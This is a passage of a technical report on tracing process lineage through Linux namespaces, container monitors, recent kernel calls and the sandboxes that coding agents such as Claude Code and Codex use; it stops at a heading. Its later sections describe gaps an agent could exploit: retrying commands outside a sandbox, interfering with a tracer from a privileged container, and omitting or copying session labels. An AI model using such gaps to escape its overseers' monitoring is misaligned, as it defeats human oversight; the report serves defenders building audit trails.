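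The standard kernel's version is also narrower than saBPF. Fomichev listed a limit of ten attachment points for the whole machine, whereas Linux had 236 LSM hooks in 2021, by Lim and colleagues' count. Containers can share an attachment point if their programs use the same hook, but a recorder that follows processes, files, sockets and messages would soon need more than ten hooks. Linux 6.0 can therefore record selected events for one container, but it probably can't support all of ProvBPF without further changes.

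### How Tetragon identifies processes and parents

Tetragon gives each program execution an `exec_id`, which is meant to be unique across the cluster and over time. The ID is encoded text containing the node's name, a time and the host PID. (A node is one machine in a Kubernetes cluster.) In the `xwing` sample, the parent's ID decodes to:

`gke-john-632-default-pool-7041cac0-9s95:13548645245839:52689`

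The parent therefore had host PID 52689. The middle number appears to be a time in nanoseconds since the node started, a little under 3 hours and 46 minutes. If the PID were reused, the new process would have a different time and so a different ID. A possible exception is a process that started before a snapshot from which two virtual machines were restored. It would have the same `exec_id` in each if Tetragon ran inside both and they kept the same node name.

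The `exec_id` identifies a program execution, so Tetragon's lineage is coarser than a full record of forks. In the `cat` example from the first section, Tetragon would correctly record `bash` 2976 as the parent of `cat` 3030. But if a shell forks a child that never calls `execve`, and that child forks a grandchild that runs `curl`, Tetragon links `curl` to the shell and skips the child. The `taskWalk` debugging flag can show that this may have happened, but Tetragon's documentation says not to rely on such flags.

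By default, each Tetragon event includes details of only the immediate parent. An investigator can follow the parent IDs from one event to the next, or the administrator can configure Tetragon to include earlier ancestors for selected event types. Tetragon reads `/proc` for processes that were already running when it started.

Developers often test Kubernetes with kind, which runs each node as a Docker container. The node's `/proc` contains the node's own PIDs, but eBPF programs read the host's, so Tetragon needs the host's `/proc` too. Tetragon's documented setup for kind mounts it inside the node at `/procHost`. The documented setup for running Tetragon as a Docker container similarly uses the host's PID and cgroup namespaces.

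Another Tetragon field, `in_init_tree`, helps identify commands that someone starts in a container from outside. It is true if a process descends from PID 1 in its PID namespace. A shell started with `kubectl exec` does not, so the field distinguishes it from the application's own processes. This fails in a pod whose containers share a PID namespace. PID 1 there is the small process that holds the namespace open, and the application and the shell both enter it from outside. By Tetragon's definition, the field would be false for both.

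Tetragon also marks commands that may be health checks, which Kubernetes runs inside containers. It identifies them by comparing the program name and arguments with the pod's configuration. The standard log file leaves out these events, so it could also leave out an intruder's command that exactly matched a health check.

Google's Container-Optimized OS has a format that links some commands to the `kubectl exec` session they came from. Google's definition of a process record includes host and container PIDs, a container ID and an identifier for that session. This link is unusual because, according to Falco's documentation, the kernel has no information about the Kubernetes user behind such a command.

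### Tracee, and containers inside containers

Tracee, an open-source monitor from Aqua Security, records forks as well as program starts. For both the parent and the child, its fork event includes the host PID and the PID inside the process's namespace. This avoids the mismatch that split processes in SPADE's graphs. Tracee also calculates an identifier for each process from its host PID and start time, and records the parent's identifier in the same form.

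Tracee detects new containers when the kernel creates their cgroups. It takes the container ID from the cgroup's path, then queries the container runtime for the image, name and pod. According to Houssel and colleagues, Tracee can restrict recording to a process, program, container or pod, among other things.

Neither Tetragon nor Tracee records a nested container as a full member of a pod. Suppose the build server's outer container belongs to a Kubernetes pod. The inner container's ID exists only in the nested engine, and neither Kubernetes nor the host's runtime has a record of it. The monitors' records for process 48210 would probably look like this:

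| Monitor | PIDs recorded | Container | Pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetragon, matching by cgroup name | 48210 | Inner | None |
| Tetragon, matching by cgroup number | 48210 and 1 | Outer | Outer container's pod |
| Tracee | 48210 and 1 | Inner | None |

The second row relies on a Tetragon option that treats cgroups created below a container as part of that container. This identifies the pod but hides the boundary between the two containers. In the third row, Tracee reads the cgroup path from the end and so gets the innermost container ID. None of the rows includes 57, the process's PID in the outer container. An investigator could still follow the parent links from 48210 to the engine's helper, 48195, and find the pod there.

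### From a process to its pod: SPIRE

The open-source system SPIRE uses the same links to issue short-lived identity documents to programs. A payment service, for example, can use its document to prove its identity to a database. Programs do not need a password to request an identity, so SPIRE relies on the kernel to determine which program is making the request.

On each node, a SPIRE agent listens on a local socket. If the `xwing` process requested an identity, the agent would proceed as follows:

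1. The agent asks the kernel which process opened the connection. The kernel returns 52699, the process's host PID.
2. The agent reads the process's cgroup path from `/proc/52699/cgroup` and extracts the container ID.
3. The agent asks the kubelet, the Kubernetes program that manages pods on that node, which pod has this container. The answer is `xwing`.
4. The agent compares the pod's Kubernetes namespace, service account and labels with rules that an administrator has registered. If they match, it issues the identity.

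In the first step, the kernel translates the PID into the agent's own PID namespace. If the agent ran in an ordinary container, the requesting process would have no PID in that namespace, and the kernel would return 0. SPIRE's standard Kubernetes setup therefore runs the agent in the host's PID namespace. The agent can't rely on the requesting process to report its own PID, because the process would report 49, which belongs to an unrelated process on the host, or could deliberately report a false PID.

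SPIRE has more time for the lookup than a monitor does because the process is waiting for a response, so its `/proc` directory normally still exists. If the kubelet has no record of a new container yet, the agent can query it again. The process could still exit during the lookup and another could receive its PID, so SPIRE also checks the start time.

The result identifies the pod and container, but not the chain of processes behind the request. By default, steps 2 to 4 would produce the same results for an intruder's shell in the `xwing` container as for the application. The kubelet has no record of nested containers, so the agent could at best identify the outer container.

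### Filtering costs in the 2026 benchmark

In August 2026, Houssel and colleagues measured how much a monitor saves by ignoring other containers early. They ran two identical containers and recorded only one of them. The recorder could discard the other's events at three points:

- before the eBPF program ran, by attaching it to a cgroup with the Linux 6.0 feature
- in the program, by comparing cgroup IDs
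- after the program, in ordinary software outside the kernel

For the process test, each container ran `echo` 50,000 times in a row. The other tests created 50,000 files and opened 50,000 web connections. The table shows the additional processor time for LSM programs:

| Filtering | Processes | Files | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program | 0.45% | 7.89% | 0.69% |
| In the program | 0.85% | 8.55% | 0.85% |
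| After the program | 1.66% | 9.55% | 1.65% |

Filtering after the program also doubled the number of records written. The differences are small in absolute terms, but there was only one unwanted container. On a node with dozens, the recorder would have far more events to discard, so early filtering would probably save more.

The process figures leave out some of the overhead of recording lineage. For each event, the test program saved the PID, program name and cgroup of the process that called `clone`, but not the child's PID. The program's LSM hook runs before the kernel assigns the child a PID. A lineage recorder would need at least one more hook to connect parent and child.

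### Lost events

Houssel and colleagues also tested complete provenance recorders, including two from 2024, ConProv and eAudit. ConProv records details that earlier container recorders lacked, such as which special privileges a process used. eAudit is designed to record quickly without losing events. It records 81 types of system call, gives each processor its own buffer and prioritizes some calls over others.

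They calculated log loss from an event whose true number they knew:

loss = (1 − *n*<sub>traced</sub> / *n*<sub>expected</sub>) × 100

For example, a recorder that captured 2,000 of 50,000 `clone` calls would have a loss of 96%.

The four recorders that build provenance graphs (CamFlow, ProvBPF, ConProv and SPADE) lost 90% to 100% of events in most tests. SPADE lost between 91% and 99%, and ConProv more than 97%. CamFlow lost no events in the process test but 95% to 96% in the other two, where it also increased processor time by 45% and 55%.

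Losses on this scale would destroy most lineages. If a recorder captured 9% of forks, the best figure in SPADE's range, and each loss were independent, a chain of three forks would survive intact with probability 0.09³, or about 1 in 1,400. Real losses tend to come in bursts when a buffer is full, so some chains might survive intact while long stretches of the record are lost.

eAudit lost no events in any test, and increased processor time by 5.9% in the network test and 12% in the file test. But it doesn't build a graph. It writes a stream of system calls, which other software has to turn into one later. In the process test, that stream contained 4.1 million edges. If the later software took each child's PID from the return value of `clone`, it would face the same mismatch inside containers as SPADE.

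Houssel and colleagues ran these stress tests with each recorder at its default settings, and larger buffers might have reduced the losses. An ordinary web server doesn't start 50,000 programs one after another, so the results give little idea of losses on a quiet server. But a large software build can start thousands of short-lived processes, and an attacker could create such a burst on purpose. The results show that a recorder's default settings may fail under load.

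Of the tools they compared, Houssel and colleagues rated only Tetragon and Tracee as aware of pods. To get this rating, a tool had to record Kubernetes events such as the start and end of a pod, so adding the pod's name would not have been enough. They tested general monitoring tools separately from provenance recorders and found that the monitoring tools also had considerable log loss. eAudit, the only provenance recorder that lost no logs, was not aware of containers or pods. Adding the cgroup ID to each eAudit event would be a plausible first step, but users would still need a separate service to match those IDs to containers and pods before the containers disappeared.

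## Process translation and lasting namespace identifiers in Linux, 2024–2026

Tetragon and Tracee read PIDs with eBPF programs that run in the kernel, and CLARION uses its own kernel module. Between 2024 and 2026, Linux gained calls that let user-space programs translate a PID between namespaces, list the machine's namespaces and refer to a namespace by a number that the kernel doesn't reassign.

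### Two forks to learn one PID

LXCFS is a program on the host that gives containers their own versions of some files in `/proc`. When a process in a container reads `/proc/uptime`, for example, LXCFS receives that process's host PID. To answer the read, it also needs the host PID of the container's first process, which has PID 1 inside the container.

Christian Brauner (2020), in *nsfs*, describes how LXCFS used to find it:

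1. LXCFS forks a helper, which calls `setns` for the reader's PID namespace. The helper itself stays outside.
2. The helper forks another process, which does belong to the namespace.
3. That process sends LXCFS a message with the sender's PID given as 1.
4. The kernel translates the 1 into the receiver's namespace, so LXCFS reads a host PID such as 48210.

LXCFS cached the results, but the forks still slowed it considerably on hosts with very many containers. The forks also added processes to the lineage record that were unrelated to the container's work.

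A program could instead search the `NSpid` lines in `/proc`, or use a pidfd, a file descriptor that refers to one process. Sarai explains in *procfs* that the pidfd's entry under `/proc/self/fdinfo` contains the PID as numbered in that copy of `/proc`. The program has to open a new file for every PID, which is wasteful when it has many to translate.

### Four translation calls

An earlier patch, *nsfs* (Brauner, 2020), would have returned only the PID of a namespace's first process. Linux 6.11, released in 2024, added calls that translate any PID in either direction. The caller opens a file such as `/proc/48195/ns/pid`, which stands for that process's PID namespace, and makes an `ioctl` request on it with a PID as the argument. The Linux kernel's header file defines four requests:

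| Request | PID supplied | PID returned |
|---|---|---|
| `NS_GET_PID_FROM_PIDNS` | In the opened namespace | Thread's, in the caller's namespace |
| `NS_GET_TGID_FROM_PIDNS` | In the opened namespace | Process's, in the caller's namespace |
| `NS_GET_PID_IN_PIDNS` | In the caller's namespace | Thread's, in the opened namespace |
| `NS_GET_TGID_IN_PIDNS` | In the caller's namespace | Process's, in the opened namespace |

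Linux gives every thread a number, and a process's PID is the number of its main thread. For a process with one thread, the `PID` and `TGID` requests return the same number.

On the build server from the first section, a program on the host would get these results:

| Opened namespace | Request | Argument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer container | `NS_GET_PID_IN_PIDNS` | 48210 | 57 |
| Outer container | `NS_GET_PID_FROM_PIDNS` | 57 | 48210 |
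| Inner container | `NS_GET_PID_IN_PIDNS` | 48210 | 1 |
| Inner container | `NS_GET_PID_IN_PIDNS` | 48195 | `ESRCH` |
| Outer container | `NS_GET_PID_FROM_PIDNS` | 57, after the process is gone | `ESRCH` |

`ESRCH` means "no such process". In the fourth row the engine's helper is running but has no PID in the inner container, while in the last row the process no longer exists. Both cases return the same error, so the caller can't tell them apart. An exited process keeps its PID until its parent collects its exit status, so translation can still succeed briefly after the exit.

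If the kernel has reassigned PID 57, the request returns the new process's host PID without warning. The pull request for Linux 6.11, Brauner's *vfs nsfs*, suggests using pidfds to guard against this. A tracer that starts from 48210 can open a pidfd for it, translate the PID, and check through the pidfd that the process is still alive. If it is, the kernel can't have reassigned 48210 in the meantime.

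According to the change history in Linux kernel's *kernel/linux.git/fs/nsfs.c, branch v7.1* (2026), a change in Linux 6.12 made the PID translation calls return `ENOTTY` instead of `ESRCH` when the kernel could not find the process. `ENOTTY` normally means that a file doesn't support the request, so a program could wrongly conclude that the kernel was too old to translate PIDs. A developer fixed the error in May 2026.

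The request numbers also changed when Linus Torvalds merged the patch. Request 6 translated into the opened namespace in the patch, but translates from it in released kernels, so a program that copied the old number would translate in the wrong direction. Programmers have to rely on the header file, because the relevant manual page, Linux man-pages' *ioctl_nsfs(2)* (2026), lists none of the four requests.

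### Namespaces that a scan of `/proc` misses

A program has to know which namespace to open before it can translate a PID. For years the only way to list namespaces was to read `/proc/PID/ns` for every process. On a host with 3,000 processes and eight types of namespace, that means reading at least 24,000 entries, most of which point to the same few namespaces. The program also needs permission to inspect all those processes.

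Even then, the list can be incomplete. Brauner points out in *Merge tag 'namespace-6.19-rc1'* that a namespace can exist without any processes if an open file, a bind mount or a child namespace keeps it alive. For example, a launcher might create a user namespace, create another inside it, start a program in the inner one and exit. The outer namespace still exists, but no process's `/proc` entry points to it, so a scan would miss the parent of the program's namespace.

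### Identifiers that last until the next restart

The namespace identifiers in earlier examples, such as 4026532270, are inode numbers. After the kernel frees a namespace, it can reuse the inode number for a new namespace. In a log that covers several months, one number may therefore refer to two unrelated containers.

Before Linux 6.18, mount and network namespaces already had an additional identifier that the kernel did not reuse (Brauner, 2025, *ns*). Linux 6.18 gave namespaces of every type such an identifier. All types share one sequence, so two equal identifiers always refer to the same namespace. A program gets the identifier with another `ioctl` request, `NS_GET_ID`.

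In the kernel source code (Brauner, 2025), the namespaces that exist from boot have fixed identifiers from 1 to 8, with 4 assigned to the host's PID namespace. Each later namespace gets the next value of a 64-bit counter. Even at a million new namespaces per second, the counter would last more than 580,000 years, so in practice the kernel never reuses an identifier while the machine is running.

The Linux kernel reuses namespace identifiers after a restart, because the counter that assigns them is an ordinary variable in the kernel's memory and begins at the same value on every boot. If a build server's outer container has PID namespace identifier 5012 today, an unrelated namespace may have that number after a restart, so a log needs to record the boot ID as well.

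MicroVMs restored from the same snapshot inherit the same boot ID and namespace ID counter, so neither can tell them apart. The host and its guests also number their namespaces separately. With a recent kernel in both, PID namespace 4 exists on the host and in every guest, and the host's kernel can't list or translate anything in a guest's process table.

### File handles and a count of visible uses

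Linux 6.18 also introduced file handles for namespaces. A file handle is a short piece of data that a program can save and later use to open the namespace. An open file keeps a namespace alive, but a handle does not, so a recorder can store thousands of them without holding up any cleanup. According to Brauner (2025), in *namespaces*, the format is stable and programs may construct handles themselves. For the outer container, the 16 bytes might contain:

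| Field | Size | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `ns_id` | 8 bytes | 5012 |
| `ns_type` | 4 bytes | 536870912, the code for a PID namespace |
| `ns_inum` | 4 bytes | 4026532270 |

The kernel may keep internal references to a namespace for a while after its last process has gone. Handles had the unintended effect of letting a program open such a namespace and bring it back into use, as Corbet explains.

Linux 6.19 prevents this with a second reference count. The existing count still determines when the kernel frees a namespace. The new active count covers only uses visible to programs: processes in the namespace, open files and bind mounts that refer to it, and child namespaces. For PID and user namespaces, a process counts until its parent collects its exit status, according to the patch description on LWN. Once the active count reaches zero, nobody can open the namespace by its handle.

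A namespace handle in an old log works only while that namespace is still active. If it fails, an investigator learns that the namespace is gone, but not when it ended, which processes it contained or what their PIDs were, because the kernel keeps no history of these details.

### `listns()`

The system call `listns()`, also new in Linux 6.19, returns the identifiers of active namespaces. Brauner (2025), in *nstree*, describes the request. Three of its fields matter for lineage:

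| Field | Purpose | Value to list all PID namespaces |
|---|---|---|
| `ns_type` | Selects types of namespace | `PID_NS` |
| `user_ns_id` | Selects namespaces that one user namespace owns | 0, for any owner |
| `ns_id` | Continues after the last identifier received | 0 on the first call |

If the inner container's PID namespace is number 5020, the call would return 4, 5012 and 5020 on a build server with no other PID namespaces. The numbers rise over time, so the inner namespace is newer than the outer one. To check whether one is inside the other, a program can open 5020 and use `NS_GET_PARENT`, an older request that Linux man-pages' *ioctl_ns(2)* demonstrates. This returns a file descriptor for the parent namespace, and `NS_GET_ID` on that descriptor returns 5012.

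This recovers how the namespaces are nested, which doesn't always match the chain of container requests. A container started by the host's Docker engine has namespace number 4 as its parent, regardless of who requested it. The owner doesn't identify the requester either, because with Docker's default settings the host's initial user namespace owns all three PID namespaces. None of the calls returns the process that created a namespace or the one that requested the container.

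A monitor that calls `listns()` every few seconds will also miss any container that starts and exits between two calls.

### Restrictions on who can list namespaces

In the original design, a process with administrator privileges in a user namespace could list the namespaces owned by that user namespace. Brauner (2026) restricted this in February in *Merge patch series "tighten nstree visibility checks"*, arguing that one privileged service should not necessarily see another's namespaces. The US vulnerability database lists the looser check on opening handles as a security flaw (NVD's *CVE-2026-43391 Detail*).

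A process must now have the `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` privilege on the host and be in the host's PID namespace to see every namespace. Any other process sees only the namespaces it is in. The nested engine on the build server therefore can't use `listns()` to find the PID namespace it created for the inner container. It can still open `/proc/57/ns/pid` in its own container and translate PIDs, since the new check doesn't cover the translation requests. Brauner described the restriction as a way to keep options open while the calls had few users, so the rules may change again.

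### Asking `/proc` which namespace it shows

Each mount of `/proc` shows PIDs from one namespace, but a program can't easily tell which namespace an existing mount uses. In *procfs*, Sarai (August 2025) proposed a request, `PROCFS_GET_PID_NAMESPACE`, that would return the namespace. The same patch series included a mount option, `pidns`, to choose the namespace for a new mount.

Brauner accepted the mount option for Linux 6.18 but left out the request, because a program can usually open `/proc/1/ns/pid` in the mounted copy instead. Sarai replied that this fails if PID 1 has blocked inspection by other processes, or if the namespace has no processes yet. Brauner then suggested a version with simpler permission checks. The request does not appear in his summary of changes for Linux 7.1.

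The mount option does make container start-up simpler to trace. Sarai (2025), in another message titled *procfs*, explains that a program previously had to fork a process, have it enter or create the PID namespace, and fork again before mounting `/proc`. With the option, the program needs neither fork, so fewer short-lived helper processes appear in the lineage. The caller can choose only its own PID namespace or one below it, so a monitor in an ordinary container can't use the option to see the host's processes.

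### Linux 7.0 and 7.1

Linux 7.0, released on April 12, 2026 (Corbet, 2026, *The first half of the 7.1 merge window*), added the flag `OPEN_TREE_NAMESPACE`, which lets one call create a mount namespace with the container's directory as its root. The container engine no longer has to copy all the host's mounts and then call `pivot_root` to replace them.

This could break CLARION's path translation, which relies on a `pivot_root` or `chroot` call to determine where a container's files are on the host. If an engine used the new flag and made neither call, CLARION would record the container's password file as plain `/etc/passwd`, like the host's. CLARION would have to intercept the new call too.

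Linux audit still has the underlying problem with paths. In the discussion of Brauner (2026), in *v7.1*, Torvalds objected to a change meant to speed up audit because it would have spread one of audit's flaws into other kernel code. Audit treats a process's working directory and root directory differently, and Torvalds wrote that it "can't deal with chroot environments". He sketched a design that would give audit access to the root directory as well, but doubted that anyone would use it to correct the paths.

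Brauner's summary for Linux 7.1 also describes new options for starting processes. With `CLONE_AUTOREAP`, a child disappears as soon as it exits, without waiting for its parent to collect its exit status, so a tracer loses the short period in which it could still translate the exited process's PID. `CLONE_PIDFD_AUTOKILL` makes the kernel kill a child when the last copy of its pidfd closes. If a sandbox launcher holds the only copy and crashes, the child dies too instead of becoming an orphan with a misleading new parent.

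Linux 7.1 also lets programs label sockets, and an eBPF monitor can use these labels to choose which traffic to record. A container engine could label the socket on which it receives requests, and a monitor could watch that socket for the process requesting a new container. The label would identify only the socket's purpose, so the monitor would still have to record the caller's PID and match each request to the container the engine started.

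## How coding and computer-use agents start sandboxes and containers, 2025–2026

A coding agent is a program that lets an AI model edit files and run commands. A computer-use agent lets a model operate applications through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Either can start a separate environment itself, which leaves an unbroken chain of forks from the agent to the environment. If it requests one from another program instead, the request is the only link between them.

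### What current products use

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs shell commands directly on the user's machine by default. According to Anthropic, users can turn on a sandbox that uses bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. Bubblewrap starts a command in new namespaces, while Seatbelt restricts a process without giving it a second PID.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and their child processes. The file tools run inside Claude Code's own process, so editing a file does not fork a new process. Hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points) and local MCP servers (helper programs that give the model more tools) run as separate processes outside the sandbox.

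OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, applies its sandbox by default (OpenAI, *Sandbox*). In November 2025 the Linux version combined Landlock, which restricts file access, with seccomp, which filters system calls (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*). Neither gives a process a new PID. In March 2026 OpenAI made bubblewrap the default. According to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, each command gets new user and PID namespaces, and usually a new network namespace when it has no network access. Landlock remains an option for older configurations.

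Both companies also run agents on their own machines. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex cloud uses containers. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes gVisor for code that the claude.ai website runs and a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, a desktop product for office work. Anthropic's comparison of sandboxing methods says that cloud sessions of Claude Code also run in a virtual machine.

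Docker Sandboxes put each agent in a microVM with its own kernel and Docker Engine. Docker runs the microVM with its own program, not Firecracker. Kubernetes (2026) presents the Kubernetes agent-sandbox project as a way to run single, long-lived workloads such as agents. According to Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, the project creates pods and leaves isolation to a runtime such as gVisor or Kata Containers.

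| Product and mode | Isolation of commands on Linux | PIDs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, default | None | No new PID namespace |
| Claude Code, sandbox on | Bubblewrap | New PID namespace |
| Codex, default | Bubblewrap and seccomp | New PID namespace |
| Codex, older option | Landlock and seccomp | No new PID namespace |
| Codex, full access | None | No new PID namespace |
| Codex cloud | Container | The container's PIDs |
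| claude.ai | gVisor | gVisor's own process table |
| Claude Cowork, Claude Code cloud sessions | Virtual machine | The guest's own process table |
| Docker Sandboxes | MicroVM | The guest's own process table |
| Kubernetes agent-sandbox | Pod | Depends on the runtime |

A product's settings don't reliably show how a particular command ran. If bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may retry it outside, subject to the user's permission settings. One session can contain the same test command twice, first with a PID inside a new namespace and then with only a host PID, so a tracer has to record each process's namespaces when the process starts.

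### One task, five routes

Suppose an agent with host PID 41000 has to run a project's tests in a fresh environment. It could use any of the five methods below. The third uses the build server from the first section, with the agent in the outer container and the tests in the inner one. The other PIDs are invented.

| Route | Recorded parent of the test process | PIDs of the test process | Cgroup | Record that joins it to the agent |
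|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child in new namespaces | Bubblewrap's helper, host PID 41013 | 41014 on the host, 2 inside | The agent's | The forks |
| Host's Docker service | containerd's supervising process, host PID 41240 | 41260 on the host, 1 inside | A new one for the container | The request to Docker |
| Docker service in the agent's container | The nested engine's supervising process, host PID 48195 | 48210 on the host, 57 in the agent's container, 1 inside | A new one below the agent's container | The nesting, for the agent's container; the request to the nested engine, for the process |
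| Pod on another node | containerd's supervising process on that node, PID 9120 | 9144 on that node, 1 inside | The pod's, on that node | The Kubernetes audit record |
| Remote microVM | A service in the guest, guest PID 212 | 240 in the guest | The guest's own | The provider's request log |

Only in the first row do the forks lead back to process 41000.

### A child process in new namespaces

Bubblewrap, running as host PID 41012, creates a helper process that has PID 1 in the new namespace. The helper starts the tests as PID 2. On the host, the `NSpid` line for the test process reads `41014 2`. The test process's lineage runs through the helper (41013) and Bubblewrap (41012) to the agent.

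Bubblewrap does not create a cgroup, so a monitor that separates environments by cgroup will treat the tests and the agent as one environment, even though they run in different PID namespaces.

Claude Code's chain has more steps. According to OddsJam, a developer whose extension for another coding agent uses Anthropic's sandbox software, the command built by that software makes bubblewrap start a shell, which starts a network relay and then a program called `apply-seccomp`. That program installs a system-call filter and starts a second shell for the user's command. According to the pull request *Replace bwrap+socat with vendored srt-launcher on Linux*, `apply-seccomp` also creates a second PID namespace inside bubblewrap's.

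A test process would then have three PIDs, perhaps `41031 9 2`, which looks like the line for a container inside a container. The number of PIDs therefore isn't a reliable count of containers. The pull request proposes a single launcher with one PID namespace, so the same command could have a different number of PIDs in different versions of the sandbox.

If Claude Code itself runs in an ordinary container, bubblewrap may lack permission to mount a new `/proc`. The `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting makes the container's existing `/proc` available instead. Suppose a test process has PID 2 in bubblewrap's namespace and PID 88 in the container. Calling `getpid()` in that process returns 2, but `/proc/2` describes whichever process has PID 2 in the container. A recorder inside the sandbox that used the returned PID to look up the program name in `/proc` would attach the wrong name to the test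 process. Codex's `--no-proc` option is for the same kind of container and could cause the same mismatch.

Even an unbroken chain of forks may not show which subagent ran a command. Claude Code can divide a task among subagents, but they all run in one process. If two subagents each run the tests, both test runs trace back to process 41000. Background sessions run in their own processes, so forks can distinguish them.

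### A container from the host's Docker service

When an agent runs `docker run` on a typical Linux host, this happens:

1. The agent forks a shell, which starts the Docker client as host PID 41205.
2. The client connects to a local socket, `/var/run/docker.sock`, and sends one request to create the container and another to start it.
3. Docker's background service, `dockerd`, passes the work to containerd.
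4. containerd starts a supervising process, 41240, which runs runc.
5. runc creates the container's first process, 41260, and exits. That process runs the tests, and 41240 becomes its parent.

The lineage of the tests runs from process 41260 to 41240 and then to the host's first process. Recording every fork as it happened would add runc and containerd to the path, but not the agent. Process 41205 descends from the agent, but it only sent messages.

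Docker's reply to a client's request to create a container includes the new container's ID, so it is better evidence than timing for matching the client to the container. A tracer could match them by time while only one agent is active, since the container starts soon after the client connects. If two agents ask for containers in the same second, the times no longer show which request led to which container.

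This route also changes how the agent's own commands appear. Anthropic warns that `docker` doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox and suggests listing patterns such as `docker compose *` as exceptions. Claude Code compares these patterns with the whole command line, so `docker compose up` runs outside the sandbox, but `make test` runs inside it even if the makefile calls Docker. The call to Docker then fails, and the model may ask to run `make test` again without the sandbox. If the user agrees, every program that `make` starts runs outside the sandbox, not just Docker.

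The same break can occur without containers when a new program is not a child of the command that requested it. When a command in WSL2, Windows' Linux environment, launches a Windows program, WSL2 sends the request to Windows over a socket. On macOS, a command can have the system open an application. Claude Code's sandbox blocks such requests by default because the application would run outside the sandbox.

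### A Docker service inside the agent's container

When the Docker service runs in the agent's own container, the tests still descend from the service, but the new container is nested inside the agent's.

An investigator without a request log can still tie the tests to the agent's container by using the host's `NSpid` line, `48210 57 1`, or the new cgroup's path. This identifies the agent if it is the only one in that container. It does not show which command requested the tests, because process 48195 supervises the test container regardless of which command requested it.

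A container engine running inside another container usually needs Docker's privileged mode, which removes most of the restrictions on the outer container. Shayon notes in *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* that developers often use this mode when they build sandboxes with nested PID namespaces. An agent that is root in a privileged container can interfere with the host, including the recorder tracing the agent.

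Docker Sandboxes avoid this by running the engine in a microVM. Docker says that agents can build and run containers there but can't reach the host's Docker service. The host then has no PIDs for the tests, and its Docker service has no record of the container. A recorder in the guest would capture only the last two of the three numbers, 57 and 1.

In February 2026, Rivet's *We Reverse-Engineered Docker Sandbox's Undocumented MicroVM API* reported that a background program, `sandboxd`, managed all of Docker's sandbox microVMs and created them in response to web requests. The user's command would therefore not have been the parent of the process that ran the microVM. Docker has since introduced a separate command, `sbx`, for creating and managing sandboxes, and its recent release notes still mention a local background program.

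### A pod on another node

In Kubernetes, the agent's request goes to the API server, and the tests may start on a node that has never run any of the agent's processes. PID 9144 on that node doesn't identify the tests on the agent's machine, where a different process may have that number. If the pod uses gVisor or Kata Containers, the node's kernel has no PID for the tests.

With agent-sandbox, the agent creates a `Sandbox` object. A controller, a program that watches for such objects, then creates the pod. This puts another program between the agent and its tests, and Kubernetes records the controller as the pod's creator.

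A pod may also exist before any agent needs it. Kuo (2026), in a May announcement of the project's progress, lists `SandboxWarmPool`, which keeps pods ready so that agents don't have to wait. An agent takes one by creating a `SandboxClaim`, which connects the agent's request to the earlier record of the pod's creation. Processes already running in the pod started before the agent's session, so a tracer should not attribute them to that session.

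The agent can run the tests in an existing pod with `kubectl exec`. Some systems instead keep a service running in the pod. In Sandbox0, a small open-source project, a program called `procd` runs as PID 1 in every sandbox pod and manages the pod's processes.

Tetragon's `in_init_tree` field would set tests started with `kubectl exec` apart from the pod's normal application, but not tests that `procd` started.

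### A remote microVM

An agent's software can request a microVM over the web without starting a local process. The agent's machine may then record only an encrypted connection from the software's own process to the provider's address. Requests to that provider all look much the same, so the record does not show which microVM a request created, or whether it created one.

In the guest, the tests usually run as a child process of a service that was waiting for commands. The identifier that the provider returned, such as `mvm-0123`, links them to the agent. The agent's software has to save this identifier because neither kernel records it.

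Claude Cowork has this gap within a single machine. The whole agent originally ran inside a virtual machine, where a recorder could have followed the forks from the agent to its commands. But the product stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the part that calls the model onto the host and left code execution in the guest. The agent's process is now in the host's process table and its commands are in the guest's, connected by a request rather than a fork.

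Customers' security teams asked why their monitoring software couldn't inspect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic explains that Cowork appears to that software as a single opaque process. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterward, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### The request as part of the lineage

Tracing lineage through the four routes that depend on a request requires a record of that request. A provenance graph can store this record as an edge from the requesting process to the new environment.

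Docker's event stream reports each new container's ID, image, name and labels, but not the process that requested it, so the stream isn't enough to trace lineage. Docker also keeps only the latest 256 events in memory. It can pass every request to an authorization plugin, which could log the contents, but the plugin doesn't receive the caller's PID.

A proxy between the agent and Docker's socket could supply the missing PID. When the client connects, the kernel gives a proxy in the host's PID namespace the caller's host PID, as it does for SPIRE's agent. The proxy's record for the example might read:

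| Field | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Host PID 41205 | The kernel |
| Request | Create a container and run the tests | The Docker client |
| Label | `agent.session=s-7f3a` | The proxy |
| Container ID | `9c41…` | Docker's reply |

An investigator can now trace the tests back to the agent. Process 41260 is in a cgroup whose path contains `9c41…`. The proxy's record connects that container to process 41205, and the forks connect 41205 to the agent. If another program relayed the client's request, the kernel would report the relay's PID, and the investigator would also need the relay's log.

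### Session labels

If every container an agent requests is labeled with the agent's session ID, as in the third row, an investigator can find them all with one search, even after the agent's processes have exited.

Unlike the audit number that Briggs proposed, a label doesn't pass from parent to child, so some program has to add it to each request for a new container. The nested engine in the third route would leave the label off unless configured to add it, but the investigator could still find the label on the outer container.

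Whether a label is good evidence depends on which program wrote it. If the model composes the `docker run` command, it can leave the label out or copy another session's. A proxy that discards the submitted value and writes its own prevents this, as long as the agent has no other way to reach Docker. No one can change the labels on an existing Docker container, but any account with permission to update a Kubernetes pod can change that pod's labels.

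Docker Compose, a tool for starting several containers together, already labels each container with a project name and the directory it was started from. These labels identify a copy of the code rather than a session, so containers started by two subagents in the same directory would get the same values.

In Kubernetes, an administrator can have the API server send each new object to a program that adds labels before the server stores it. With agent-sandbox, labeling each pod with the account that requested it would give every pod the controller's name, because the controller creates all the pods. The agent's own account creates the `Sandbox` object, so the label has to go into that object's pod template.

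A label is also reliable only if each environment serves one session. The agent-sandbox project is meant for environments that keep their state for a long time. If two sessions used the same pod in turn, the first session's label would wrongly cover the second, so the tracer would have to record when each session started and stopped using the pod.

### The Kubernetes audit record

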